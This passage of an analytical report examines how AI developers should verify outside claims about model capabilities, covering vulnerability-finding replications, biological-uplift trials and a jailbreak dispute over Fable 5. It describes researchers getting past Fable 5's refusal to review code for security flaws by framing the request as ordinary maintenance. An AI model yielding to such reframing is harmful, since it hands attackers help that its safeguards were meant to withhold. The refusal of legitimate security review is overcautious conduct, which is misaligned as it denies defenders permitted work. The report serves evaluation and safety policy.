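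Semgrep's own test has weaknesses too. On FreeBSD, a model could earn the lowest passing score by naming the right function, even when it had seen only that function. The top score, which no model earned, depended on a size limit that the single function apparently doesn't contain. DeepSeek R1 returned nothing in three of its eight FreeBSD runs on the single function, which may reflect a technical fault. Zero successes in eight runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. By comparison, Anthropic made about a thousand runs across OpenBSD.

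Vidoc Security comes closest to showing that public models can do the searching, because the model divided up the file itself. But Vidoc chose the file, and it doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other chunks. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks. If agents wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless ones, a reviewer would have had to check about four false leads to find one real flaw, even in a file known to contain one. The title of Vidoc's post is also too broad, because both models only partly reproduced two of the five cases, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. At least one model fully reproduced each of the other three.

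None of these companies reports having had access to Mythos Preview, so none ran it in its own set-up. Their tests can show what public models do with a given amount of help, but not how much better Mythos Preview would have done with the same help.

### AISLE's whole-codebase scan

The obvious objection to Fort's first test was that he had told the models where to look. In *System Over Model*, Fort responded with a free scanner called nano-analyzer, which sends every file in a project to a cheap model. The model describes the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings in several sceptical rounds. The prompts contain general advice on common flaws in C and C++ but nothing about any particular file.

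He first tested it on the complete FreeBSD file, with three runs for each of six models. It found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed version and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 on the repaired version. A report was therefore 13 times as likely on the flawed version, compared with 1.5 times in the earlier test. The two tests shared only some models and used different tasks, but much of the improvement probably came from the scaffold's sceptical rounds.

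Fort counted only false reports of this one flaw, so the figures don't include anything else the scanner wrongly flagged. Even with a ratio of 13, if one file in 1,000 in a large project contained a serious flaw, a flagged file would have only about a 1.3% chance of containing one.

He then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort took the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest and examined them with AI coding assistants. Some were real. One was a memory flaw about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating. Another, which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed, was a bug in the same subsystem as the one Mythos Preview found. All the experiments that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model fees.

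These flaws were new, so nobody could have hinted at them, and this test is much better evidence than the first. It is less clear how much GPT-5.4 nano contributed. Fort doesn't say which models the coding assistants used or how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real. A useful control would be to give the same assistants 40 randomly chosen files and see whether they find as many flaws without the scanner. Fort also doesn't report rediscovering the subtle OpenBSD flaw.

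### The curl results

Testing a model on software whose vulnerabilities are not yet known avoids the problem of hindsight, and the best-known case is curl. Only one of Mythos's five findings in the May scan proved to be a vulnerability, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He noted that other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were already gone when Mythos scanned the code.

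But curl's June 24 release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project according to Stenberg. SecurityWeek reports that four were medium severity and 14 were low. AISLE (2026) had reported six of them, including one that had been in curl since 2001 and so was there when Mythos scanned it.

In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had no findings listed. Fort (2026) wrote in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then scanned curl and submitted 29 reports, and that the maintainers confirmed six low-severity vulnerabilities within days. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service for open-source projects, submitted another 45 reports. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs.

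| Scan of curl | Vulnerabilities reported | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| Mythos, by late August | 0 | 0 |
| AISLE, late August | 29 | At least 6 |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The November success rate looks worse partly because curl had raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg also doesn't know which model OSS-Scanner uses.

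The order of the scans makes them hard to compare. AISLE notes that the curl project had been using its tool since February, so the Mythos scan in May was looking for what AISLE's tool had missed. In August, AISLE's tool went second. Each time, the second scan could show that the first tool had missed something, but not that the second tool was better overall. Testing that would require running both tools separately on the same version of the code, with the same budget.

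The curl scans also compare whole products. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) illustrates how much the product around a model can matter. Semgrep looked for 144 confirmed flaws of one type, which let a user open somebody else's records. The share GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds, more than the difference between the best and worst models without a special scaffold. Mythos found only 13.9% of the flaws, and 14 of the 16 other basic configurations found more. But Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which was looking for many other types of flaw, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method.

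### Finding flaws and building exploits

In June, Epoch AI compiled the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two skills. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, based mostly on tests of exploit building. The interval for GPT-5.5 is 1 to 5 months. The size of the lead is uncertain, but Anthropic's tests also point to a clear jump in exploit building. The outside replications don't contradict this, because none of them included an attempt to build an exploit.

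Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have been far better at finding them, or people may have been looking harder, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

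The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports a more direct comparison by the security company XBOW. In XBOW's tests, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models had the source code. This is a substantial improvement in an ability that older models already had.

The two skills are connected. In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), the company's founder argues that exploit building was the biggest advance because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A model that can write one can discard its own false alarms. With GPT-5.4 nano, discarding them took several rounds of review and a person, and the results were less reliable.

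Open-weight models were still behind on attacks in the summer. NIST reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. AISI put the best open-weight models only four to five months behind on narrower tasks, but warned that this didn't predict when they would match Mythos Preview. The April claim that small open models could match Mythos was unsupported for exploits. But with Kimi K3.1 Pro catching up on simulated networks by November, anyone who relied on open models being behind would have had to recheck within months.

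### Who gains from which answer

Each company's conclusion suits its business. AISLE sells a system that works with many models, and Fort argues that the system matters more than the model. Vidoc Security concludes that companies need outside tools to use public models, and it sells such a tool. Semgrep sells a product that combines models with conventional code analysis, and it found in its test that this combination worked better than giving a model a whole file. Anthropic benefits if customers believe it has a model too powerful to release, although restricting the model also cost it sales. XBOW, which praised Mythos Preview, sells security testing and had early access to the model.

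Some independent commentators also had ties to AISLE. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, cited AISLE's work when he described Mythos as marketing hype, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that he advises AISLE. Stenberg has publicly endorsed AISLE's tool, but he also reported its rivals' results in detail and let anyone inspect the November reports.

These interests probably affected what the companies chose to test more than what they reported. AISLE gave the models the most help, and Semgrep's headline is based on the test that gave them the least. Both companies published their results for each model, and AISLE even published the 12 false alarms, so readers can correct for these choices.

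### Which assessments the results should have reopened

Fort's first test gave most developers little reason to reopen their assessments, because the models couldn't tell flawed code from repaired code. The exception was gpt-oss-120b. If OpenAI's assessment had assumed that this model couldn't explain a subtle flaw in code it was shown, OpenAI should have retested that assumption without the hint.

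The nano-analyzer scan deserved a faster response. It found new flaws in a major operating system using a very cheap model and a scaffold that anyone can download. Any developer whose inability argument assumed that small models couldn't do this should have rerun its tests with the scanner. Whether the argument still held would depend on the attacker. Someone who can sort through 40 technical reports would gain a lot from the scanner, but the data analyst with $1,000 would still have to recognise the real flaws and exploit them.

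Vidoc's results contradicted less than its title implied. Anthropic had written in March that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than exploiting them, so it would have expected the model to find known flaws in a chosen file. OpenAI needed to check whether its assessment of GPT-5.4 supported the same expectation. Semgrep's negative results did not justify closing an investigation into any of these models, because eight runs with a simple prompt are a weak attempt at elicitation.

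The most relevant outside result on exploits got much less attention. Carlini and colleagues mention that an independent company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. In Anthropic's tests, that model's success rate at building exploits without human help had been near zero. Both results can be true, but an assessment of only unassisted attacks would have missed what a skilled person could do with the model. Anthropic should have asked for the logs and measured how much guidance the person gave.

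The curl findings can't be attributed to any one model, because Fort doesn't name the models behind them. He says in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE can work with widely available models and models derived from open-source ones. Developers of open-weight models therefore have good reason to ask AISLE which models it used and how much it trained them.

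## Checking claims about biological weapons capability

No one may build a biological weapon to check a claim about a model's capability, so the evidence always comes from a proxy, a safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. A developer can check a hacking claim more directly, by letting the model attack a copy of the target.

| Proxy | What a good result shows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
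| Test questions | The model knows the facts, or can diagnose a problem that an expert has described | Whether a novice would know what to ask and could act on the answer |
| Expert ratings of written plans | Someone using the model can write a plan that experts find plausible | Whether the plan would work in a laboratory |
| Harmless laboratory tasks | Someone using the model can do practical work resembling part of the dangerous task | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining all the steps |

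A good result on any of these proxies is weak evidence of uplift unless a similar group of people tried the same task without the model. Much of the public argument about AI and biological weapons began with two studies that had no such group.

### The 2023 studies

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) describes a classroom exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues concluded from the groups' reports that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

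The researchers openly described their method as a qualitative exercise rather than a rigorous experiment. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, and there was no comparison group with only search engines. The exercise therefore can't show how much of what participants learned came from the chatbots.

A few months later, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) ran a larger exercise, reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. The version with safeguards nearly always refused, while the version that had lost them through extra training nearly always tried to help. In one to three hours, nobody obtained all the information needed to get a particular virus,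 though one person came very close.

This study compared versions of a model with and without safeguards, so it shows the effect of the safeguards, not how much the model added to a web search. When participants missed a piece of information, Gopal and colleagues asked the unsafeguarded model for it themselves and got it every time. But they already knew what to ask for, which is the same advantage that Fort's hint gave the small models on the OpenBSD flaw.

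Critics focused on the missing internet-only group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) said that the MIT exercise lacked a "critical baseline". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) made a similar point about the Llama study, adding that the omission left the study unable to show that open models increase the risk, but didn't make it flawed. The essay *Propaganda or Science* traced every biological citation in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models. It found that, apart from statements by Anthropic that outsiders couldn't check, the evidence came from one experiment without a control group.

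*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published in the same month as the MIT exercise, called it an open question whether chatbots were better than search engines at teaching such topics. It said they might be, because a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt to a beginner and raise points that the user didn't know to ask about.

### RAND's controlled study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, compared teams that had a chatbot with teams that didn't. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, with three teams in each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a different chatbot each. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan.

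Four biology experts and four security experts then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They explained their highest and lowest scores to each other before settling on final ones. Mouton and colleagues calculated a plan's viability from its biological score B and its operational score O:

viability = √(B × O)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability of 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

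The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The published scores imply that the 95% interval for a chatbot's effect runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of summer 2023 didn't greatly improve scores, but it doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

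Mouton and colleagues concluded that attack planning was beyond the models' abilities. The low scores give this some support, since no team produced a workable plan with or without a chatbot. But one of the chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards. To show that the model itself lacked the ability, the study would have had to give teams a version without safeguards.

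An extra team, whose members were highly experienced with chatbots, got the highest score, 5.24. Someone could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from this result, but the chat logs and interviews suggested that the team did well mostly because it read academic papers carefully. Also, only four experts rated its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

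OpenAI's study of 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs, also found no statistically significant uplift, according to Peppin and colleagues. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither result was conclusive, given the limitations both organisations acknowledged.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical work. From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five harmless tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Three of the tasks formed a core series modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

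An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

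The participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though even this fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. (These steps aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because the same people did them in order.)

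Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate makes better use of the data, but it deserves less weight than one from an analysis planned in advance.

### Statistical power

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and how many of them succeed. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. They recruited enough people for 90% power at those rates, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they had assumed.

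| Success rate without models | Success rate with models | Chance that the trial detects the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18.8% (assumed beforehand) | 40.4% | 90% |
| 6.6% (observed) | 17% (odds tripled) | 73% |
| 6.6% (observed) | 12% (odds doubled) | 36% |

Even if the models had nearly doubled the number of novices who could finish, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three. Detecting it with 90% power would take roughly 450 people in each group. The trial therefore doesn't prove that chatbots don't help novices, but it does make it unlikely that they have the very large effects some people expected.

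Hong and colleagues also collected forecasts from biology experts and skilled forecasters, who predicted, on average, that 12% of the novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, considers the 6.6% baseline valuable in itself, because people had disagreed about it and later trials can now build on it.

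### Why test scores look more alarming

On test questions, the same generation of models looked far more dangerous. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

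Models have kept improving on such tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best models scored about 52% on a demanding virology test, compared with about 22% for experts.

The results of the tests and the laboratory trial can both be right. Experts write the test questions, with the relevant details in the right terms. A novice with a failing experiment may not know which details matter, or may not recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using models, so those novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' ability. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to them, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Real data are also messier than test data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing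 tests use images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday work.

A shortage of practical skill is only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. One task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 began their last attempt with a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 20% of all 60.

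The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. That is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't measure how much. The 29 people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory than the rest. Two of the authors' colleagues at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the reanalysis, had worked on the 2023 studies, so a new trial by a different group would be especially welcome.

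Developers have mostly based their decisions on tests and written plans. Zhang and colleagues say Anthropic's trials of bioweapons planning contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a 2.53-fold uplift in those trials.

Developers generally kept their existing biological ratings for the 2026 models covered in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. One kept its "High" rating and called the uplift "modest". For another model, the developer found it "less clear" that the model was below the higher of two thresholds. For a third, experts judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and the developer concluded that the model had not crossed that higher threshold. These decisions are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a developer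 can reasonably add safeguards when it can no longer show that a model is harmless. Citing them as evidence that a novice with the model can make a weapon would be misleading.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work, and recommends reporting the figures separately for each kind of user. A trained team may gain proportionally less than a novice, but a small gain could matter more because the team can already do most of the work. METR notes that trials with experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

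### Checking a new claim

Suppose a developer has argued that its model can't enable novices to make biological weapons, and a student reports that the model supplied "everything needed" to make a dangerous virus. The developer should first identify the proxy, meaning the evidence used in place of a direct test of that ability. Here the proxy is a written answer, and even a perfect one wouldn't show that the student could carry it out.

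*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory, built by scientists in Shanghai, where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments. Turner points out that people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The scientists' work didn't establish that novices could do anything dangerous with the laboratory, or measure how much help they would get.

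Next, the developer should find out what the student could have obtained without the model. Someone with a similar background can spend the same time on the same question using only a search engine. Their browser needs to block the AI summaries that now appear in ordinary search results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. One such comparison can reveal only a large difference, but it takes a day, and the developer can run a proper trial if the claim still seems plausible afterward.

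Another comparison is with models that people can already download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether its Beam model helped novices with planning more than Kimi K3 did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection says the result was not statistically significant. This comparison is useful for deciding whether one more release adds to the risk, but it can hide a gradual increase. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the boiling frog. If each of ten models raised a novice's chance of success by 10% over the one before, no single increase would look serious, but together they would multiply the original chance by about 2.6. Including a group with only internet access in every trial would show the total increase.

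The developer then needs experts with permission to see hazardous material. They should rate the model's answer alongside the one from the search engine, without knowing which is which. At least two should score each answer independently before they discuss it. They should judge whether each step is correct, whether any essential step is missing, and whether a novice would notice the mistakes. As in RAND's formula, many correct steps shouldn't make up for a fatal error.

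A confidential reviewer should decide what to publish. The model version, the number of attempts, the participants' backgrounds, the comparison group, and the scores and their intervals are usually safe to include. Publishing the prompts, answers or scoring checklist is usually unsafe, as is publishing a list of the steps the model got wrong, because an attacker could use that list to see what to fix.

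Gopal and colleagues redacted the key information from their study and kept their checklist private. That was responsible, but it left readers unable to judge how close the participants came to their goal. An independent reviewer could have checked the scoring and published a verdict, as in the controlled tier of disclosure. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on the board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies. For a disputed claim, the developer should choose reviewers with no such connection to either side.

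### Acting before there is proof

Conclusive proof that a novice can use a model to make a biological weapon might come only from an attack, so a developer has to act on weaker evidence or not act at all. People disagree about how much evidence the developer should wait for.

The slowness of trials is a strong reason to act early. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. By the time its results came out in February 2026, the models it tested were out of date. METR adds that safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger will start too late. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse anyway, because the simplest routes need only basic laboratory skills.

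Early alarms, however, have a poor record. The 2023 studies couldn't support the conclusions people drew from them, and forecasters overestimated the effect in the one large laboratory trial. Peppin and colleagues argue that knowledge is only one of many things an attacker needs, and that policy should be based on precise, tested accounts of how AI would increase the danger. Unnecessary restrictions also harm people, since filters as broad as those on Claude Fable 5 would stop vaccine researchers too.

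METR's distinction between building safeguards and switching them on resolves part of this disagreement. A developer can build and test filters on weak evidence, with little disruption to users, and require stronger evidence before it blocks legitimate work. Nobody can recall released weights, so a developer about to release them has much more reason to act on a suggestive result. A trial with only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds is weak evidence that such a release is safe.

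## Deciding whether to reopen the assessment

After a developer has reproduced an outside result and found the source of the capability, it still has to decide whether to reopen its assessment. It may have good reason to do so while the finding is still uncertain, or to leave the assessment unchanged even if the finding is true.

### From the finding to the decision

The developer should write down only what has been verified about the finding and look for the assumption in the assessment that it contradicts. Then it should check whether the assessment's conclusion still follows without that assumption.

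Suppose the developer concluded that its model couldn't help a novice attack a power station. The novice would need the model to find flaws in industrial software and to move through a network unnoticed, and the model had failed tests of both. If an outsider shows that the model can find the flaws, the conclusion still holds, because the attack also requires moving through the network unnoticed. But the argument now depends entirely on the test of that ability, so the developer should recheck it.

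It is worse if the outsider shows that the developer's testers got far less out of the model than they could have. Both test results relied on those testers, so neither is still good evidence of what the model can't do.

| Decision | When to choose it | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close | The finding is false, or contradicts nothing in the assessment | Files the report with the reason |
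| Record and watch | The finding casts some doubt on an assumption, but the conclusion holds without it | Files the report under that assumption and sets a date to look again |
| Targeted retest | The conclusion depends on the assumption, and one test could settle the matter | Reruns that test with the outsider's method |
| Full reassessment | The assumption has failed, and several results depend on it | Redoes every test that relied on it |
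| Restrict at once | Waiting for the checks could allow severe harm | Limits access while a retest or reassessment continues |

The assumption about testers is especially doubtful. Anthropic (2026) reports that in October 2024 it found some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". Best-of-N means keeping the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting means having the model reason in steps before it answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models' capabilities, but an outsider could have tried both techniques in an afternoon.

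### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts at a practice attack. In the developer's own tests, the model succeeds in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6%, with a 95% interval of 2–16%. The whole interval is below 20%, so the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold.

Then an outside team publishes a scaffold. When the developer reproduces the result with 40 fresh runs, the model succeeds in 12 of them, or 30% (interval 18–45%).

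The model may or may not have crossed the threshold. If its true success rate with the scaffold were exactly 20%, it would do this well about 9% of the time. The evidence is much stronger against the developer's other assumption, that outsiders wouldn't get much more from the model than its own testers did. If the two set-ups were equally good, the outside one would lead by this much only about three times in a thousand.

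The developer therefore reopens the assessment, even though nobody has shown that the model is above the threshold. It should also recheck any other test in which its staff used the same elicitation methods, including tests of other models.

Different results would have led to different decisions:

| Reproduced result | Did the outsiders get more from the model? | Is the model above 20%? | Decision |
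| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 40 (4–23%) | No clear sign | Probably not | Record and watch, or make more runs if they are cheap |
| 12 of 40 (18–45%) | Yes | Probably, but not certainly | Reopen |
| 20 of 40 (35–65%) | Yes | Yes | Reopen, and apply the stronger safeguards |

More runs could settle whether the 30% result is really above the threshold. If the developer does 60 more runs and 18 succeed, the combined result of 30 out of 100 has an interval of 22–40%. The developer should fix the number of runs in advance so that it can't keep going until it gets the answer it wants.

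The original conclusion would be hard to restore with more runs, though. Even if all 60 new runs failed, the combined interval would be 7% to just under 20%. The developer could more plausibly restore it by finding a fault in the test, such as a scaffold that gives the model part of the answer.

### Several weak reports about one assumption

A report that is weak evidence by itself can matter if other reports cast doubt on the same assumption. The developer will notice this only if it keeps weak reports and groups reports by the assumption they challenge.

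Suppose an organization thinks there is a 2% chance that its testers badly underestimated a model. Three reports arrive with incomplete logs, each three times as likely to appear if the testers did underestimate the model as if they didn't. A full reassessment would cost $1 million and missing the problem would cost $5 million, so, as in triage, the reassessment is worthwhile once the probability of a bad underestimate passes 20%.

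| Reports so far | Probability if the reports are independent | Probability if the later ones reuse the first one's scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 16% | 7% |
| 3 | 36% | 8% |

Three independent reports together justify the reassessment, though no single one does. The last column assumes that the three claimants shared a scaffold. A fault in it would have misled all of them, so each report after the first is only 1.2 times as likely if the problem is real as if it is not.

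Reports can also share a weakness when two teams use the same faulty benchmark or one claimant repeats another. Several of the spring 2026 replications of Claude Mythos Preview's findings used the same two flaws from Anthropic's announcement, so their agreement about FreeBSD was weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of teams.

Unreported failures to find a capability can also mislead a developer. If 200 people test a model and 1.5% of them get a false alarm, the developer should expect about three reports even if the model lacks the capability. The developer can't know exactly how many people tried, but it can run the method itself and ask claimants who else has tried it.

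### Restricting a model before the checks finish

A developer doesn't need to believe a claim to restrict a model because of it. It needs to expect that the restriction will prevent more harm than it causes while the checks continue. For each day of checking, that means:

probability that the claim is true × daily harm if it is true × share of that harm the restriction would prevent > daily cost of the restriction

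For example, suppose the claim has a 10% chance of being true, the harm would be $4 million a day if it is, and a restriction would prevent half of that harm. The restriction's expected benefit is $200,000 a day. Blocking one feature at a cost of $50,000 a day would be worthwhile, but suspending the whole model at $5 million a day would not. If the possible harm is a pandemic, the daily harm is so large that even a small chance of the claim being true could justify suspending the model.

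It is easy to overlook what share of the harm a restriction would prevent. That share is close to zero if attackers can get the same help from another model or have already downloaded the weights, and higher if the model is unusual and the developer controls all access to it. A restriction should have an end date and a stated test for lifting it, so that it doesn't become permanent because nobody finished checking.

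OpenAI already acts before it has proof in some cases. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company was "unable to rule out" that they had. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

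Astra was still unreleased, so caution was less disruptive than it would have been for a model with millions of users. But the standard of evidence shouldn't depend on who produced the result. If an internal result of 12 in 40 would have made a developer treat the model as above the threshold, a reproduced outside result of 12 in 40 should too.

Anthropic's draft plan for jailbreaks sets a later trigger. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. If a developer had reproduced that jailbreak a week earlier, it should have acted then.

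### The June 2026 order

An outside claim almost certainly played a part in the US government's decision to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12. Anthropic traces the order to the Amazon researchers' report, and the government's side has given a similar account. According to *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, published by Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had reported a jailbreak. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised it in a phone call with the White House.

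S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees export controls, told a House committee the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had called. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter to Anthropic cited the danger that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. The Amazon report probably prompted the order, but officials may also have had unpublished evidence.

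The best public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

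This was a claim about safeguards, but the decision rule still applies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* notes that the company had predicted narrow bypasses at launch. It had concluded that the public version of the model gave attackers no unique help. The Amazon result didn't contradict that conclusion, because weaker models could find the same flaws.

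However, those retests showed only that the tasks in the report were easy enough for weaker models. They left open what the bypass would have produced on tasks that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can do. The right next step was a targeted retest with harder code, but Anthropic's account describes no such test. It might have been reasonable to briefly restrict Fable 5's help with code while someone ran that test.

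The actual order was much broader. It also covered Mythos 5, but a way past Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether they could have avoided the order. Sacks says that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. But in the same statement, it said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, so it knew more than that complaint suggests.

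Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier nearly always blocks the technique, so a fix was possible, but the drop in Fable 5's debugging score showed she was right that fixing it would weaken the model.

The episode led Anthropic to propose scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion and probably high on the last, since anyone might phrase a request that way. Anthropic hasn't explained how to combine the scores. A low score on the first criterion should probably limit the total, because it hardly matters how easy a technique is to find if it adds nothing to existing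 tools.

### What company policies and laws require

Company policies mostly describe when a developer must test a new model. They are much less clear about what the developer must do when an outsider learns something new about an existing model.

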